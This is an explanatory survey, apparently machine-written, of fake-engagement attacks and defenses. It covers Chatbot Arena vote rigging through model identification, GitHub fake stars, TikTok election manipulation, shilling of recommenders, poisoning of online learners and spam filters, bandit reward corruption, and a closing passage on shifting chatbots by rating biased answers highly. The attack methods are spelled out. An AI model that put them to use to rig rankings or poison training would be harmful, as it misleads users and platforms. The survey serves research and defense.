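In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) showed visitors to an experimental music site an inverted popularity chart. Among 12,207 participants, most songs that falsely appeared popular became more popular, and most that falsely appeared unpopular became less so. But the best songs eventually recovered, and people downloaded fewer songs overall. False popularity can therefore reduce the total engagement that a platform earns money from.

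### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Some rankings consist entirely of votes. Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing language models, shows a visitor answers from two anonymous models and asks which is better. It fits the votes to the Bradley–Terry model, in which model $i$ beats model $j$ with probability

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}}$$

and $R$ is a model's rating. AI companies advertise their places on this leaderboard, so they have a motive to cheat.

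Suppose a model has won half of 5,000 battles against equally rated opponents. A hundred fraudulent wins would raise its rating by about 7 points, and a thousand would raise it by about 58. Where neighboring models are only a few points apart, even a hundred could move the model up a place.

The attacker must first recognize the model, since the site hides the models' names until after the vote. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues (2025) identified with more than 95 percent accuracy which model had written an answer. In an offline simulation, roughly a thousand votes were then enough to change the leaderboard. But the site has about 190 models, and only around 1 percent of battles involve any particular one, so an attacker who votes only on the target would have to go through some 100,000 battles to cast that many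 votes.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found a way around this in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*. All the ratings are linked, so a vote between two other models can help the target. The attacker can vote against the rival ranked just above the target, or for a model that the target has often beaten, which makes those past wins count for more. In simulations that added votes to about 1.7 million historical ones, hundreds of rigged votes were enough to improve a model's rank. The researchers also tested several defenses and concluded that the site needed more work on preventing such attacks.

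The site's operators took part in the study by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues. They already used bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and a system for detecting malicious users, and began adding CAPTCHAs and logins. The study estimates that these measures make an attack much more expensive. Neither team rigged the live leaderboard, so the vote counts apply only if the fraudulent votes get past the site's checks.

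### Stars on GitHub

On GitHub, where programmers share code, users can star a project to bookmark it or show approval. Developers often use star counts to judge whether software is popular and trustworthy. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub*, He, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched activity from 2019 to 2024 for accounts that did almost nothing except star a project, and for groups of accounts that starred the same projects at about the same time.

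Suspected fake stars increased sharply in 2024. That July, about 16 percent of the projects that gained at least 50 stars showed signs of a fake-star campaign. Most campaigns promoted short-lived projects that contained malware disguised as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. The researchers inferred which stars were fake from patterns of behavior and could not see who had paid for them.

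For projects that seemed to want ordinary growth, fake stars attracted genuine ones for less than two months and then became a disadvantage. In the formula above, $r$ was too low to sustain the growth. A malware distributor may need only a few days of apparent popularity, so this limit matters little to them.

### Romania's annulled election

One disputed case of fake engagement is Romania's presidential election. On November 24, 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had put far behind, won the first round with 23 percent of the vote after a campaign that relied heavily on TikTok. On December 6, two days before the runoff, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the election, citing manipulation of voters, undeclared campaign financing and unequal treatment of the candidates online.

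Intelligence documents that the Romanian president declassified on December 4 describe a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote. Nearly 800 were created in 2016 and had been mostly inactive. The documents also report that one user paid $381,000 to people who promoted Georgescu, and that TikTok did not label his videos as political advertising, which gave them an advantage over other candidates' videos. The documents compare the campaign to Russian operations elsewhere but contain little evidence of who directed it.

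The Romanian news site Snoop later found that the National Liberal Party, then part of the government, had paid for an influencer campaign whose messages ended up helping Georgescu. Some of the activity that looked like a foreign operation may therefore have begun as ordinary but poorly disclosed domestic campaigning.

TikTok said it had removed several small networks around the time of the vote. It later reported removing a network of more than 27,000 accounts that had promoted Georgescu and a nationalist party, and it attributed the network to a seller of fake engagement. This supports the claim that fake accounts were used to help him, but such a seller can have customers of any nationality. The number of accounts also does not show how many voters saw his videos because of them.

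On December 17, 2024, the European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It is investigating whether the company did enough to limit risks to elections, particularly from manipulation of its recommender and from paid political content. By the end of 2025, the Commission had not announced a finding on whether TikTok broke the law. Romania held a new election in May 2025, after the authorities had barred Georgescu from running, and Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, won.

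The effect on votes is much harder to establish than the existence of fake accounts. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the candidate in third place, so the fake engagement put him in the runoff only if it won him hundreds of thousands of votes. Estimating that number would require knowing which users saw his videos because of fake engagement, and how they would have voted otherwise. TikTok holds the viewing records, and the ballot is secret. Paid influencers, genuine supporters and anger at the established parties also increased his audience. Unlike the experiments with random votes, the election had no comparison group that saw the same campaign without the fake accounts.

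## Simulated attacks compared with spam on real platforms

If researchers know which reviewers in a public dataset are spammers, they can retrain a recommender without them to see what the spam changed, which outsiders could not do with TikTok's recommender. Shrestha, Spezzano and Pera (2021) ran this experiment on Yelp and Amazon reviews in *An Empirical Analysis of Collaborative Recommender Systems Robustness to Shilling Attacks*. They found much smaller effects than researchers usually report for simulated attacks.

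### Training with and without the spammers

The study used two datasets from Yelp and two from Amazon. In the Yelp datasets, anyone who had written at least one review that Yelp's filter rejected counted as a spammer. In the Amazon datasets, a spammer was anyone who had written at least one four- or five-star review that no more than 40 percent of voters found helpful.

| Dataset | Users | Items | Ratings per user | Ratings per item | Spammers | Prediction shift |
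|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp hotels | 5,027 | 72 | 1.2 | 81 | 14.9% | 0.087–0.159 |
| Yelp restaurants | 34,523 | 129 | 1.9 | 512 | 20.3% | 0.119–0.160 |
| Amazon beauty | 167,725 | 29,004 | 1.5 | 9 | 3.6% | 0.110–0.130 |
| Amazon health | 311,636 | 39,539 | 1.4 | 11 | 4.1% | 0.100–0.105 |

Shrestha and colleagues trained five algorithms (an item-based nearest-neighbor method and four kinds of matrix factorization) on each dataset, then retrained them with all the spammers removed. Predictions for the items that spammers had reviewed changed by 0.087 to 0.160 on average, compared with the 0.5 to 1.5 they cite for simulated attacks. They doubted that such small shifts would promote or demote any item. The hit ratio at 5 changed by at most about 0.1 percentage points.

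The two largest shifts came from the algorithm trained with the pairwise ranking loss, whose scores are not star ratings. The largest shift among the other four algorithms was 0.148.

The restaurant data contain enough spammers to matter, about one for every four genuine users. That is an attack size of 25 percent, while most simulations use 1 to 5 percent. But the 0.5 to 1.5 range of prediction shifts leaves out the weaker simulated attacks, such as Lam and Riedl's random profiles, which shifted item-based predictions by only 0.07.

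### Why the shifts were small

Most users in these datasets had rated only one or two items. If the spammers were similar, their profiles had almost no filler items. A profile that rates only the target can't make the target look similar to other items that people like, so it does little beyond raising the target's average rating. On Yelp, where the average restaurant had about 500 ratings, a few fake ones would hardly change even the average. Amazon products had about ten ratings each, so a few fake ones could change the average more, and this explanation is weaker there.

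A simulated attacker uses every account to push the same few items. Real spammers presumably worked for many different businesses, and those in the hotel data gave one-star ratings more often than genuine users did, so some of their effects would cancel out. The average hit ratio is a poor measure here because every list has only five places. If spammers had reviewed every item, the average would be the same with and without them. The restaurant data probably came close to this, with about 7,000 spammers and only 129 restaurants.

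The study also measured prediction shift by averaging the size of each change and ignoring its direction, which most simulations don't do. If one prediction rises by 0.1 and another falls by 0.1, this measure gives 0.1, while the usual one gives zero. The average net change may therefore have been even smaller than the reported figures. But an average over thousands of products can hide a large effect on a few that received many fake reviews.

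Removing any group of users changes the training data and moves predictions somewhat. A better estimate of the effect of spam would subtract the shift that comes from removing genuine users:

$$E=D(S)-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}D(G_b)$$

Here $D(S)$ is the shift after removing the spammers, and each $G_b$ is a random group of genuine users with the same number of accounts and ratings. If removing the spammers shifted predictions by 0.12 and removing the groups of genuine users shifted them by 0.10, spam would account for only 0.02. Shrestha and colleagues did not include this control.

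*Who is Really Affected by Fraudulent Reviews?* (Shrestha, Spezzano and Pera, 2018), an earlier version of the study, gives another reason for caution. It used one of the five algorithms with the same settings and found a shift of 0.047 on the Amazon health data. The 2021 study reports 0.101, more than twice as much, and doesn't explain the difference.

### Which users the spam affected

Shrestha and colleagues also examined whether the small averages hid larger effects on some users. They scored how closely each user $u$ agreed with the majority:

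$$f_u=1-\frac{1}{n_u}\sum_i\frac{|r_{u,i}-g_i|}{4}$$

The sum runs over the $n_u$ items the user rated. The value $g_i$ is the average of item $i$'s ratings, each multiplied by its rater's score. A user scores 0.4 if their ratings differ from these values by an average of 2.4 stars.

On Yelp, removing the spammers improved rating predictions for almost every group of users. On Amazon, it mostly improved them for users who scored 0.4 or less and made them worse for everyone else. Among these low scorers, 14 of the 19 statistically significant differences were improvements.

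The study describes the low scorers as the users most affected by spam and reports that they make up 25 percent of genuine users in the health data and 29 percent in the beauty data. These percentages don't measure how many people received worse recommendations. Because there are fewer than two ratings per user, a single complaint about a well-liked product could also put someone in this group, whatever their tastes.

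Part of this pattern may come from how Amazon spam was defined. Suppose six genuine users give a product five stars and two give it one star, for an average of 4.0. Two spammers who give it five stars raise the average to 4.2. If the system predicts the average, removing the spammers moves the prediction closer to the two low ratings and further from the six high ones. The same would happen if the two supposed spammers were honest customers whose reviews readers found unhelpful. Shrestha and colleagues suggest instead that removing spammers who rate like the majority also removes useful information about the majority's tastes.

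The quality of users' top-five lists followed a different pattern. On Amazon, removing the spammers improved it in 28 of 47 significant comparisons, regardless of the type of user. In the 2018 version, the harm was greatest on Yelp, where spam worsened recommendations for 26.6 percent of genuine users in the restaurant data, compared with 5.6 percent for health products and 0.7 percent for beauty products on Amazon. Both versions report that spam affects users unevenly, but they differ on how many users it harms and on which site.

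### What the spam labels miss

According to Amos, Maio and Mittal (2022), in *Reviews in motion*, Yelp's filter can reject a review because it appears fake, because the business asked for it, or because it isn't useful. In 2020, they revisited the businesses in a widely used Yelp dataset from 2012, which is also the source of Shrestha and colleagues' Yelp data. Yelp had changed its decision on 8.69 percent of the reviews. Across their datasets, 1,233 reviews changed category more than once, so a later decision isn't necessarily more accurate.

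Yelp leaves rejected reviews out of its ratings, so training with them shows what might happen if the site had no filter. Fake reviews that got past the filter are in the data whether or not the rejected ones are included, so the comparison can't measure their effect and is most likely to miss the best-disguised attacks.

Sellers buy fake reviews to improve their ratings and reputation, whereas a simulated attacker chooses every rating to influence the recommender. The study is therefore better evidence about everyday spam than about what a deliberate attack could achieve.

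Researchers now have better labels for fake reviews. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (2024) draws on thousands of Amazon products and trains its detector on actual fake reviews, whereas earlier work relied on proxies or on reviews written for laboratory studies. Researchers could repeat the experiment with such data instead of inferring spam from helpfulness votes.

### How the dataset changes the result

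The choice of dataset can make a simulated attack look much stronger or weaker. Deldjoo, Di Noia and colleagues (2020), in *How Dataset Characteristics Affect the Robustness of Collaborative Recommendation Models*, measured this by drawing 600 random samples from each of three datasets: MovieLens films, Yelp businesses and Last.fm music. They ran six template attacks of three sizes on three algorithms, for a total of 97,200 simulations. They then fitted a regression that predicts the rise in the target's hit ratio at 10:

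$$\Delta H=\theta_0+\theta_1\log_{10}\frac{UI}{1000}+\theta_2\log_{10}\frac{U}{I}+\theta_3\log_{10}\frac{R}{UI}+\cdots$$

where $U$, $I$ and $R$ are the numbers of users, items and ratings. The first three variables measure the size of the rating matrix, the number of users per item, and density, the share of cells that contain a rating. The remaining terms cover how unevenly the ratings are spread and how much they vary. Depending on the attack, algorithm and dataset, these properties explained between about 66 and 91 percent of the variation in the attack's effect.

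*Adversarial Machine Learning in Recommender Systems* (Merra, 2021) gives the full coefficients for an attack size of 1 percent. The table converts the coefficients for random profiles, with all three datasets combined, into the change in $\Delta H$ when one property doubles and the others stay the same.

| Property that doubles | User-based | Item-based | Matrix factorization |
|---|---|---|---|
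| Size of the matrix | −6 points | −3 points | +1 point |
| Users per item | +5 points | +3 points | +6 points |
| Density | −22 points | −17 points | −8 points |

Higher density weakened attacks because a denser matrix with the same numbers of users and items contains more genuine ratings to offset the fake ones. The main exception was matrix factorization on Yelp, where denser samples were more vulnerable to most of the attacks. A larger matrix protected the nearest-neighbor methods but not matrix factorization.

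The samples had at most 2,500 users, so a 1 percent attack needed no more than 25 fake accounts. Yet random profiles raised the target's hit ratio on the user-based system by 18 percentage points in an average MovieLens sample, 61 in a Yelp sample and 72 in a Last.fm sample. The regressions show which properties matter within this range, but they can't predict what would happen on a platform with millions of users.

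### Other reasons simulated attacks look stronger

Many simulations let the attacker see ratings that would be hard to collect. In *On the Feasibility of Crawling-based Attacks against Recommender Systems*, Aiolli, Conti and colleagues tested an attacker who could collect ratings only by visiting user and item pages, and who stopped after 0.5 percent of them. The attacker then used these ratings to build fake profiles and attack a nearest-neighbor recommender, with an attack size of 5 percent.

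Almost every version of the attack worked on FilmTrust, which has 1,507 users and 2,071 films, but none worked on BookCrossing, which has 1,891 users and 17,631 books. On the largest datasets, including one from Netflix with 480,000 users, every attack that used the collected ratings failed. The target's predicted rating typically rose by about one point, but this seldom put the target in the top ten. Shrestha and colleagues measured shifts less than a sixth as large.

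Aiolli and colleagues suggest that attacks succeed on small, dense datasets. The regression results support the claim about size, at least for nearest-neighbor methods, but not the claim about density. The number of users per item may explain the difference better. BookCrossing has nine books for every user, and in the regressions attacks were weaker when there were fewer users per item.

Most simulations also retrain the recommender on all the fake profiles, as if the operator had no filter. When Aiolli and colleagues applied two simple statistical checks to their MovieLens 1M data, they caught at least 84 percent of the fake profiles built from random, average and bandwagon templates, but no more than 10 percent of those copied from genuine users. Filtering would therefore weaken some attacks far more than others.

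Researchers often choose unpopular targets, which start with few hits and are easy to promote. In *IndirectAD*, an attack size of 0.1 percent raised an Amazon book's hit ratio at 20 from zero to 1.14 percent. The relative gain is infinite, but the increase probably represents only 12 of the 1,050 users tested.

Giving an attack's size as a percentage also hides how much work it would take on a large platform. *IndirectAD* notes that on a site with a million users, a 1 percent attack would take 10,000 accounts and a 0.05 percent attack would take 500.

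Some of these differences may make real platforms easier to attack than simulations suggest. Amazon's review data are far sparser than MovieLens, which should make attacks easier according to the regressions. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* warns that testing with impractical attacks may make recommenders look safer than they are. For example, attacks that use only ratings miss the weaknesses of systems that also learn from review text.

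### What a field test would need

Researchers have manipulated live systems. Yang, Gong and Cai used fake visits, and *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles* (2022) cites a successful experiment on Google Search. In such a test, an outsider can see that a list has changed but not how many people saw the change.

A platform could run a more decisive test because it controls the recommender and records what each user sees. It could pair similar items, choose one from each pair at random, and add activity to that item from test accounts. Random choice matters because a seller may buy reviews just when a product is struggling or an advertising campaign begins, which makes it hard to tell what effect the reviews had. The platform would keep its usual filters on, and the main outcome would be how many genuine users saw each item in their recommendations.

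The test would also need to separate the recommender's response from people's reactions to a higher star rating. For half of the promoted items, the platform could hide the fake ratings from the product page but still train on them. Any extra recommendations for those items would then start with the recommender's training on the fake ratings, although genuine users who responded to those recommendations could add to the effect. The test should include popular and obscure items, use several attack sizes, and compare profiles that imitate everyday spam with profiles computed by optimization.

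Such a test would mislead some customers and could take sales from competing sellers. A safer alternative is to train private copies of the platform's real model on its full data, once with known fake accounts, once without them, and several times with matched groups of genuine users removed. This would show how fake accounts change the recommendations of a full-size system, but not how real people would respond.

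## Algorithms that update after every interaction

Most of the attacks described so far take effect only when the platform next retrains its model. Some platforms train continuously instead. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, built a system called Monolith that learns from users' actions as they arrive, and uses it in its product BytePlus Recommend.

### From a click to the model in minutes

*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes how a click reaches the model. One queue records what users do, and another records the user and item data used to make each recommendation. A program called the joiner matches records from the two queues to make training examples. A training server uses the examples to adjust the model's parameters, then sends the changed parameters to the servers that make live recommendations.

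Monolith gives each user and item its own vector and sends changed vectors to the live servers within minutes. It copies the neural network's weights, which all users and items share, only once a day because they change more slowly.

This speed improves predictions. In a week-long live test on an advertising model, continuous training raised the AUC, which here measures how well the model ranks clicked ads above unclicked ones, by 14 to 18 percent over batch training. On a public dataset of ad clicks, updating every half hour brought a much smaller gain, from 79.43 to 79.80 percent. A platform that sees gains like those in the live test may be unwilling to slow its updates to check accounts first.

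Liu and colleagues don't discuss attackers, but fast updates would help an attacker, who could watch the recommendations and see within minutes whether a batch of fake clicks had worked. The 18 rounds of an AGAS campaign, which could take more than two weeks on a platform that retrains nightly, might fit into a few hours. The operator would have only minutes to recognize a fake click before it affected genuine users.

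Some features that ByteDance added to save memory and survive crashes could limit an attack. Monolith creates a vector for an account only after the account has appeared a certain number of times, so a fake account that clicks once or twice may never get one, though its clicks could still move the vector of an established item. Monolith also deletes the vectors of inactive accounts, but this doesn't reverse a fake account's effect on the target item. The operator could reverse it by restoring one of the system's daily snapshots, but the model would lose what it had since learned from genuine users.

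### Earlier attacks on spam filters

Spam filters also learn from data that outsiders send them. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes scores each word $w$ as

$$P(w)=\frac{p_S(w)}{p_S(w)+p_H(w)}$$

where $p_S(w)$ is the share of spam messages in the training data that contain the word, and $p_H(w)$ is the share of legitimate messages that do. A score near 1 means that the word is typical of spam.

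The attacker sends messages that contain tens of thousands of ordinary words. The filter's owner correctly labels them as spam, and the scores of all those words rise. Suppose the training data contain 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a word appears in 20 legitimate messages and no spam, so its score is 0. After 100 attack messages that contain the word, it appears in 1.96 percent of spam and 0.4 percent of legitimate messages, and its score rises to $1.96/2.36=0.83$.

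In the experiments, attack messages that made up 1 percent of the training messages caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36 percent of legitimate email. Counting messages understates the size of the attack, because each attack message contained up to 90,000 words. When attack messages made up 2 percent of the total, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the other email.

A company competing for a contract could also block a rival's bid by sending spam that contains words likely to appear in the bid. Nelson and colleagues added 300 such messages to a 5,000-message inbox. When the attacker guessed 30 percent of the words in each target message, the attack changed how the filter classified 60 percent of the 20 targets.

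The study tested a defense that trained the filter with and without each new message and rejected messages that made it less accurate. This caught every message from the dictionary attack and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the targeted attack, which affects only how the filter classifies a message that has yet to arrive. The study assumed that the filter retrains periodically, such as once a week, which leaves time for these tests. A recommender that trains on a stream of clicks within minutes could hardly retrain separately for each click.

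Spammers have tried to corrupt Gmail's spam filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam." In *Attacks against machine learning*, Google's Elie Bursztein (2018) counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, but did not say whether any of them changed the filter. He recommends limiting how much of the training data can come from a small group of users or IP addresses. He also recommends comparing each new model with the old one on the same traffic, and releasing it only if it correctly classifies a fixed set of examples. Comparing and testing models this way requires a delay between training and release, which continuous training is meant to remove. Chatbots that train on users' ratings of their answers face a similar risk.

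### Steering a sequence of updates

A single step shows how a fake click changes a model that learns online. Suppose the model stores one number $\theta$ for the target item and predicts that a viewer will click with probability $\sigma(\theta)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Let $z_t$ be 1 for a click and 0 for a view without one. With the usual loss for predicting clicks, the online update from the opening section becomes

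$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\eta\left(z_t-\sigma(\theta_t)\right)$$

If $\theta$ is −3, the predicted click rate is 4.7 percent. With a step size $\eta$ of 0.1, one fake click changes $\theta$ to $-3+0.1(1-0.047)=-2.905$, which raises the prediction to 5.2 percent. Twenty fake clicks in a row raise it to 23 percent.

The effect fades if genuine viewers keep seeing the item and clicking at the original rate. In this example, the effect of one fake click halves after about 150 genuine views, on average. A popular item may get those views in seconds, while an obscure one could keep its inflated score for weeks. If an attacker lowers an item's score so far that the system stops recommending it, the item may get too few genuine views to correct the score.

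Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, treated the attack as an optimization problem in which the attacker can alter a limited number of the $T$ examples in a stream. If people will use only the final model, the attacker maximizes some measure of damage $f(\theta_T)$. If the model is in use throughout, as in a live recommender, the attacker maximizes $\sum_t f(\theta_t)$. The attacker computes the effect of altering an example the same way as in unrolled training, but must also decide which positions in the stream to alter.

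Wang and Chaudhuri tested their attacks on simple classifiers that learned from streams of 400 examples, including images and email. Altering examples near the end of the stream damaged the final model most if the step size stayed constant or shrank slowly. If it shrank quickly, altering examples at the start worked best, because later examples hardly changed the model. Models with quickly shrinking step sizes were also the most vulnerable. When attacks were judged on every intermediate model, the most effective method overall was to alter some early examples and then others at regular intervals. They recommend methods in which no model depends heavily on a few examples, such as averaging the parameters over the second half of the steps, but they did not test this defense.

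Their attacker knows the entire stream in advance. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, dropped this assumption and described the attack as a control problem. At each step, the attacker sees the current model $\theta_t$ and the incoming example $z_t$, and replaces the example with $a_t$ to minimize

$$\mathbb E\sum_{t}\gamma^t\left[\lambda\,g(\theta_t)+c(z_t,a_t)\right]$$

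Here $g$ measures how far the model is from what the attacker wants, $c$ is the cost of changing the example, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The factor $\gamma < 1$ gives later steps less weight. The attacker estimates future data from the data seen so far, plans several steps ahead, makes only the first change, then plans again. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard proved that this method comes closer to the best possible attack as the estimate improves.

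In both studies, the attacker can replace genuine examples, but fake users can only add examples to the stream, and the genuine examples that arrive between them repeatedly counteract their effect on the model.

### Bandit algorithms and regret

A recommender also influences what data it collects, since people mostly click on what it shows them. Bandit algorithms are designed for this situation. They repeatedly choose one of $K$ options, called arms, and observe a reward only for the chosen arm. A news site can use one to learn which article gets the most clicks. The algorithm has to divide readers between the article that looks best so far and others that might turn out better.

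Regret measures the cost of choosing worse arms:

$$\mathcal R(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\mu^*-\mu_{i_t}\right)$$

Here $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best arm, and $\mu_{i_t}$ is the average reward of the arm chosen in round $t$. If 5 percent of readers click the best article and 3 percent click another, showing the second to 1,000 readers adds 20 clicks to the regret. A good algorithm's regret grows only in proportion to $\log T$.

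A common algorithm called UCB, for upper confidence bound, tries every arm once and then always chooses the one with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_i+3s\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_i}}$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the arm's average reward so far, $N_i$ is the number of times the algorithm has chosen it, and $s$ measures how noisy the rewards are. The second term is a bonus that gives rarely chosen arms another chance.

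### Why a little tampering is enough

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker who sits between the users and the algorithm. The attacker sees each arm the algorithm chooses and its reward, and can reduce the reward before the algorithm records it. The attacker wants to make the algorithm choose a target arm that isn't the best one.

The attacker leaves the target's rewards alone. Whenever UCB chooses another arm $i$, the attacker reduces the reward just enough to keep that arm's average at least $\Delta_0$ below a cautious estimate of the target's average. UCB will then choose arm $i$ again only if its bonus makes up the difference, which requires

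$$3s\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_i}}>\Delta_0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad N_i<\frac{9s^2\log t}{\Delta_0^2}$$

Over $T$ rounds, UCB therefore chooses arm $i$ only about $9s^2\log T/\Delta_0^2$ times, and the attacker acts only in those rounds. The average reduction is roughly $\Delta_0$ plus the arm's real advantage over the target. Since this average doesn't grow with $T$, the total reduction grows only in proportion to $\log T$. Going from a million rounds to a billion increases $\log T$ by only 50%.

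The attacker has to change few rewards because UCB quickly stops choosing arms that look bad. Raising the target's rewards instead would require changes in almost every round.

The same argument works for ε-greedy, an algorithm that usually chooses the arm with the best average but sometimes picks one at random. If the probability of a random pick falls in proportion to $1/t$, the number of random picks grows with $\log T$. In a simulation with two arms, the attack made ε-greedy choose the worse arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 rounds without the attack. Against UCB, it succeeded in all but 2 of 10 million rounds.

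*Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) established the first lower bound on the total reward corruption needed to attack UCB and presented an attack that nearly matches it. The paper suggests that randomized algorithms such as ε-greedy may be harder to exploit.

### What fake users can do to a bandit

Jun and colleagues had in mind an attacker inside a company's data pipeline, for example at the point where the system matches each reward with the choice that earned it, which is the joiner's task in Monolith. Someone who only controls accounts can't change what genuine users click. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, add that real clicks and ratings have a minimum and a maximum, whereas the earlier attack could subtract any amount from a reward. One advantage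 of fake users is that they can often rate any item, not only the one the algorithm just chose.

The attack by Zeng and colleagues only adds records. It waits until a rival arm has $N$ genuine records with an average of $\hat\mu$. It then adds $n$ fake ones with the lowest possible reward, $r_{\min}$, to bring the average down to a level $\ell$ somewhat below the target's average:

$$\frac{N\hat\mu+n\,r_{\min}}{N+n}\le\ell\qquad\text{requires}\qquad n\ge N\,\frac{\hat\mu-\ell}{\ell-r_{\min}}$$

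Suppose the rival has had 400 views, half of which led to clicks. The attacker needs 600 fake views without a click if $\ell$ is 20 percent, and 3,600 if $\ell$ is 5 percent. The attack sets $N$ in proportion to $\log T$, so the number of fake records also grows with $\log T$.

Zeng and colleagues simulated a choice among ten MovieLens films and targeted the least popular one. Over a million rounds, UCB chose the target 99.68 percent of the time. Almost all the other choices came while the attacker waited for each of the other nine films to collect about 346 genuine records. When the same fake records were added at random times, UCB chose the target only 0.02 percent of the time, so timing was essential. Adding the fake records in batches of at most ten per film, with pauses in between, worked just as well as adding them all at once.

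With this test's settings, $\ell$ was at least 0.3 below the target's average. If the lowest reward is 0, the attack can work only when more than 30 percent of the target's ratings are positive. If the target's click rate were a few percent, the attacker would have to use a smaller margin, wait for much more genuine data, and then add more fake records to outweigh that data.

The study also assumes that the platform has no filter and makes the same recommendations to everyone. UCB receives genuine feedback only about the film it has just chosen, whereas people on a site with a search box can find and rate other items on their own. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback dilutes the fake records, and that if it keeps arriving at a steady rate, the number of fake records needed may grow in proportion to $T$.

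### Online ranking

Many sites show a list, and an online ranker learns from clicks how to order it. A missing click is hard to interpret because the user may never have looked that far down. The position-based model gives each place on the list its own probability that the user looks at it. The cascade model assumes the user reads from the top and clicks the first attractive item.

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Click Feedback*, designed attacks on UCB-based rankers for both models and a general attack that works on any ranking algorithm. In each case, the ranker selects the target in $T-o(T)$ rounds at a total cost of $o(T)$, so the share of rounds without the target and the average cost per round both shrink toward zero. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Stochastic Click Models* (2023) presents one attack on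 any ranker whose average regret shrinks toward zero and another that targets BatchRank and TopRank.

Zeng and colleagues list both studies among those in which the attacker can keep interfering with feedback throughout the process. The two studies are therefore better evidence of what someone with access to a site's click records could do than of what fake accounts could do.

### Bandits that tolerate corruption

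Other researchers have designed bandit algorithms that work even if some rewards are false. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, give click fraud as an example. A bot repeatedly runs searches that bring up a competitor's ad and never clicks on it, so the ad appears unattractive. They measure the total corruption as

$$C=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_a\left|\tilde r_t(a)-r_t(a)\right|$$

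where $r_t(a)$ is the reward that arm $a$ would really earn in round $t$, and $\tilde r_t(a)$ is the reward after tampering. The attacker must decide on the changes before learning which arm the algorithm will choose.

Even this weaker attacker can defeat a standard algorithm that tries the arms in turn and drops any that look clearly worse than another. The attacker can make it drop the best arm by corrupting roughly the first $\log T$ rounds. The algorithm never tries that arm again, so its regret grows in proportion to $T$.

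Lykouris and colleagues run several copies of this algorithm side by side and choose one at random in each round, some much less often than others. A copy that handles one round in 64 receives on average only 1/64 of the corruption, though it also learns more slowly. When a slower copy rules out an arm, the faster ones drop it too. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret is at most of the order of

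$$\sum_{a\ne a^*}\frac{KC\log(KT/\delta)+\log T}{\Delta_a}\,\log(KT/\delta)$$

where $a^*$ is the best arm and $\Delta_a$ is the gap between its average reward and that of arm $a$. Without corruption, the bound is slightly worse than UCB's. Each unit of corruption adds an amount that rises with the number of arms and is larger when the gaps are small. The algorithm doesn't need to know $C$ in advance.

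Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, improved this with an algorithm called BARBAR, which never drops an arm. It works in periods of increasing length and chooses arms that look bad less often, but still gives them some rounds. Each period uses only the data from the one before, so the influence of old corruption fades. The regret is at most of the order of

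$$KC+\sum_{i\ne i^*}\frac{\log T}{\Delta_i}\,\log\!\left(\frac K\delta\log T\right)$$

The corruption term no longer depends on the gaps. With ten arms, gaps of 0.1 and $C=100$, corruption adds 90,000 to the earlier bound and 1,000 to this one, ignoring constants and logarithms. Lykouris and colleagues proved that any algorithm whose regret grows only with $\log T$ on clean data must, in some cases, have regret that grows in proportion to $C$.

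These guarantees are consistent with Jun and colleagues' finding that tampering in proportion to $\log T$ is enough to control a bandit. Their attacker acts after seeing the algorithm's choice, and so needs to tamper only in the few rounds when the algorithm picks an arm other than the target. An attacker who has to decide beforehand can't tell which rounds those will be and would have to corrupt nearly every round, which makes $C$ grow in proportion to $T$.

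A bot that clicks only if the site offers the target fits the weaker model, because it follows a rule that the attacker set in advance. Each visit therefore adds at most 1 to $C$. To keep control of the recommendations against BARBAR, the attacker would have to increase bot visits in proportion to the site's traffic. BARBAR's guarantee doesn't cover fake ratings of items that the algorithm did not choose. Guarantees for rating-based recommenders instead limit the effect of a given number of fake profiles.

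If run exactly as published, BARBAR would also choose all the arms equally often for a long time. With ten arms, a million rounds and $\delta=0.05$, this first period lasts about 106,000 rounds. An operator would probably use smaller constants than the proof requires. A harder problem is that both robust algorithms assume each arm's average reward stays the same, whereas ByteDance built Monolith because users' interests keep changing. BARBAR's later periods are so long that it could be slow to detect when a new video overtakes an old favorite.

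## Chatbots that learn from their users' feedback

Chatbot users also give feedback by pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, adding heart reactions or typing complaints. If the company trains its model on this feedback, one person's reactions can affect the answers everyone else receives. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on hidden manipulation of AI models, describes how an attacker could abuse this without breaking into the company's systems. The attacker repeatedly elicits biased answers and rates them highly, which gradually shifts the model.

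### Tay

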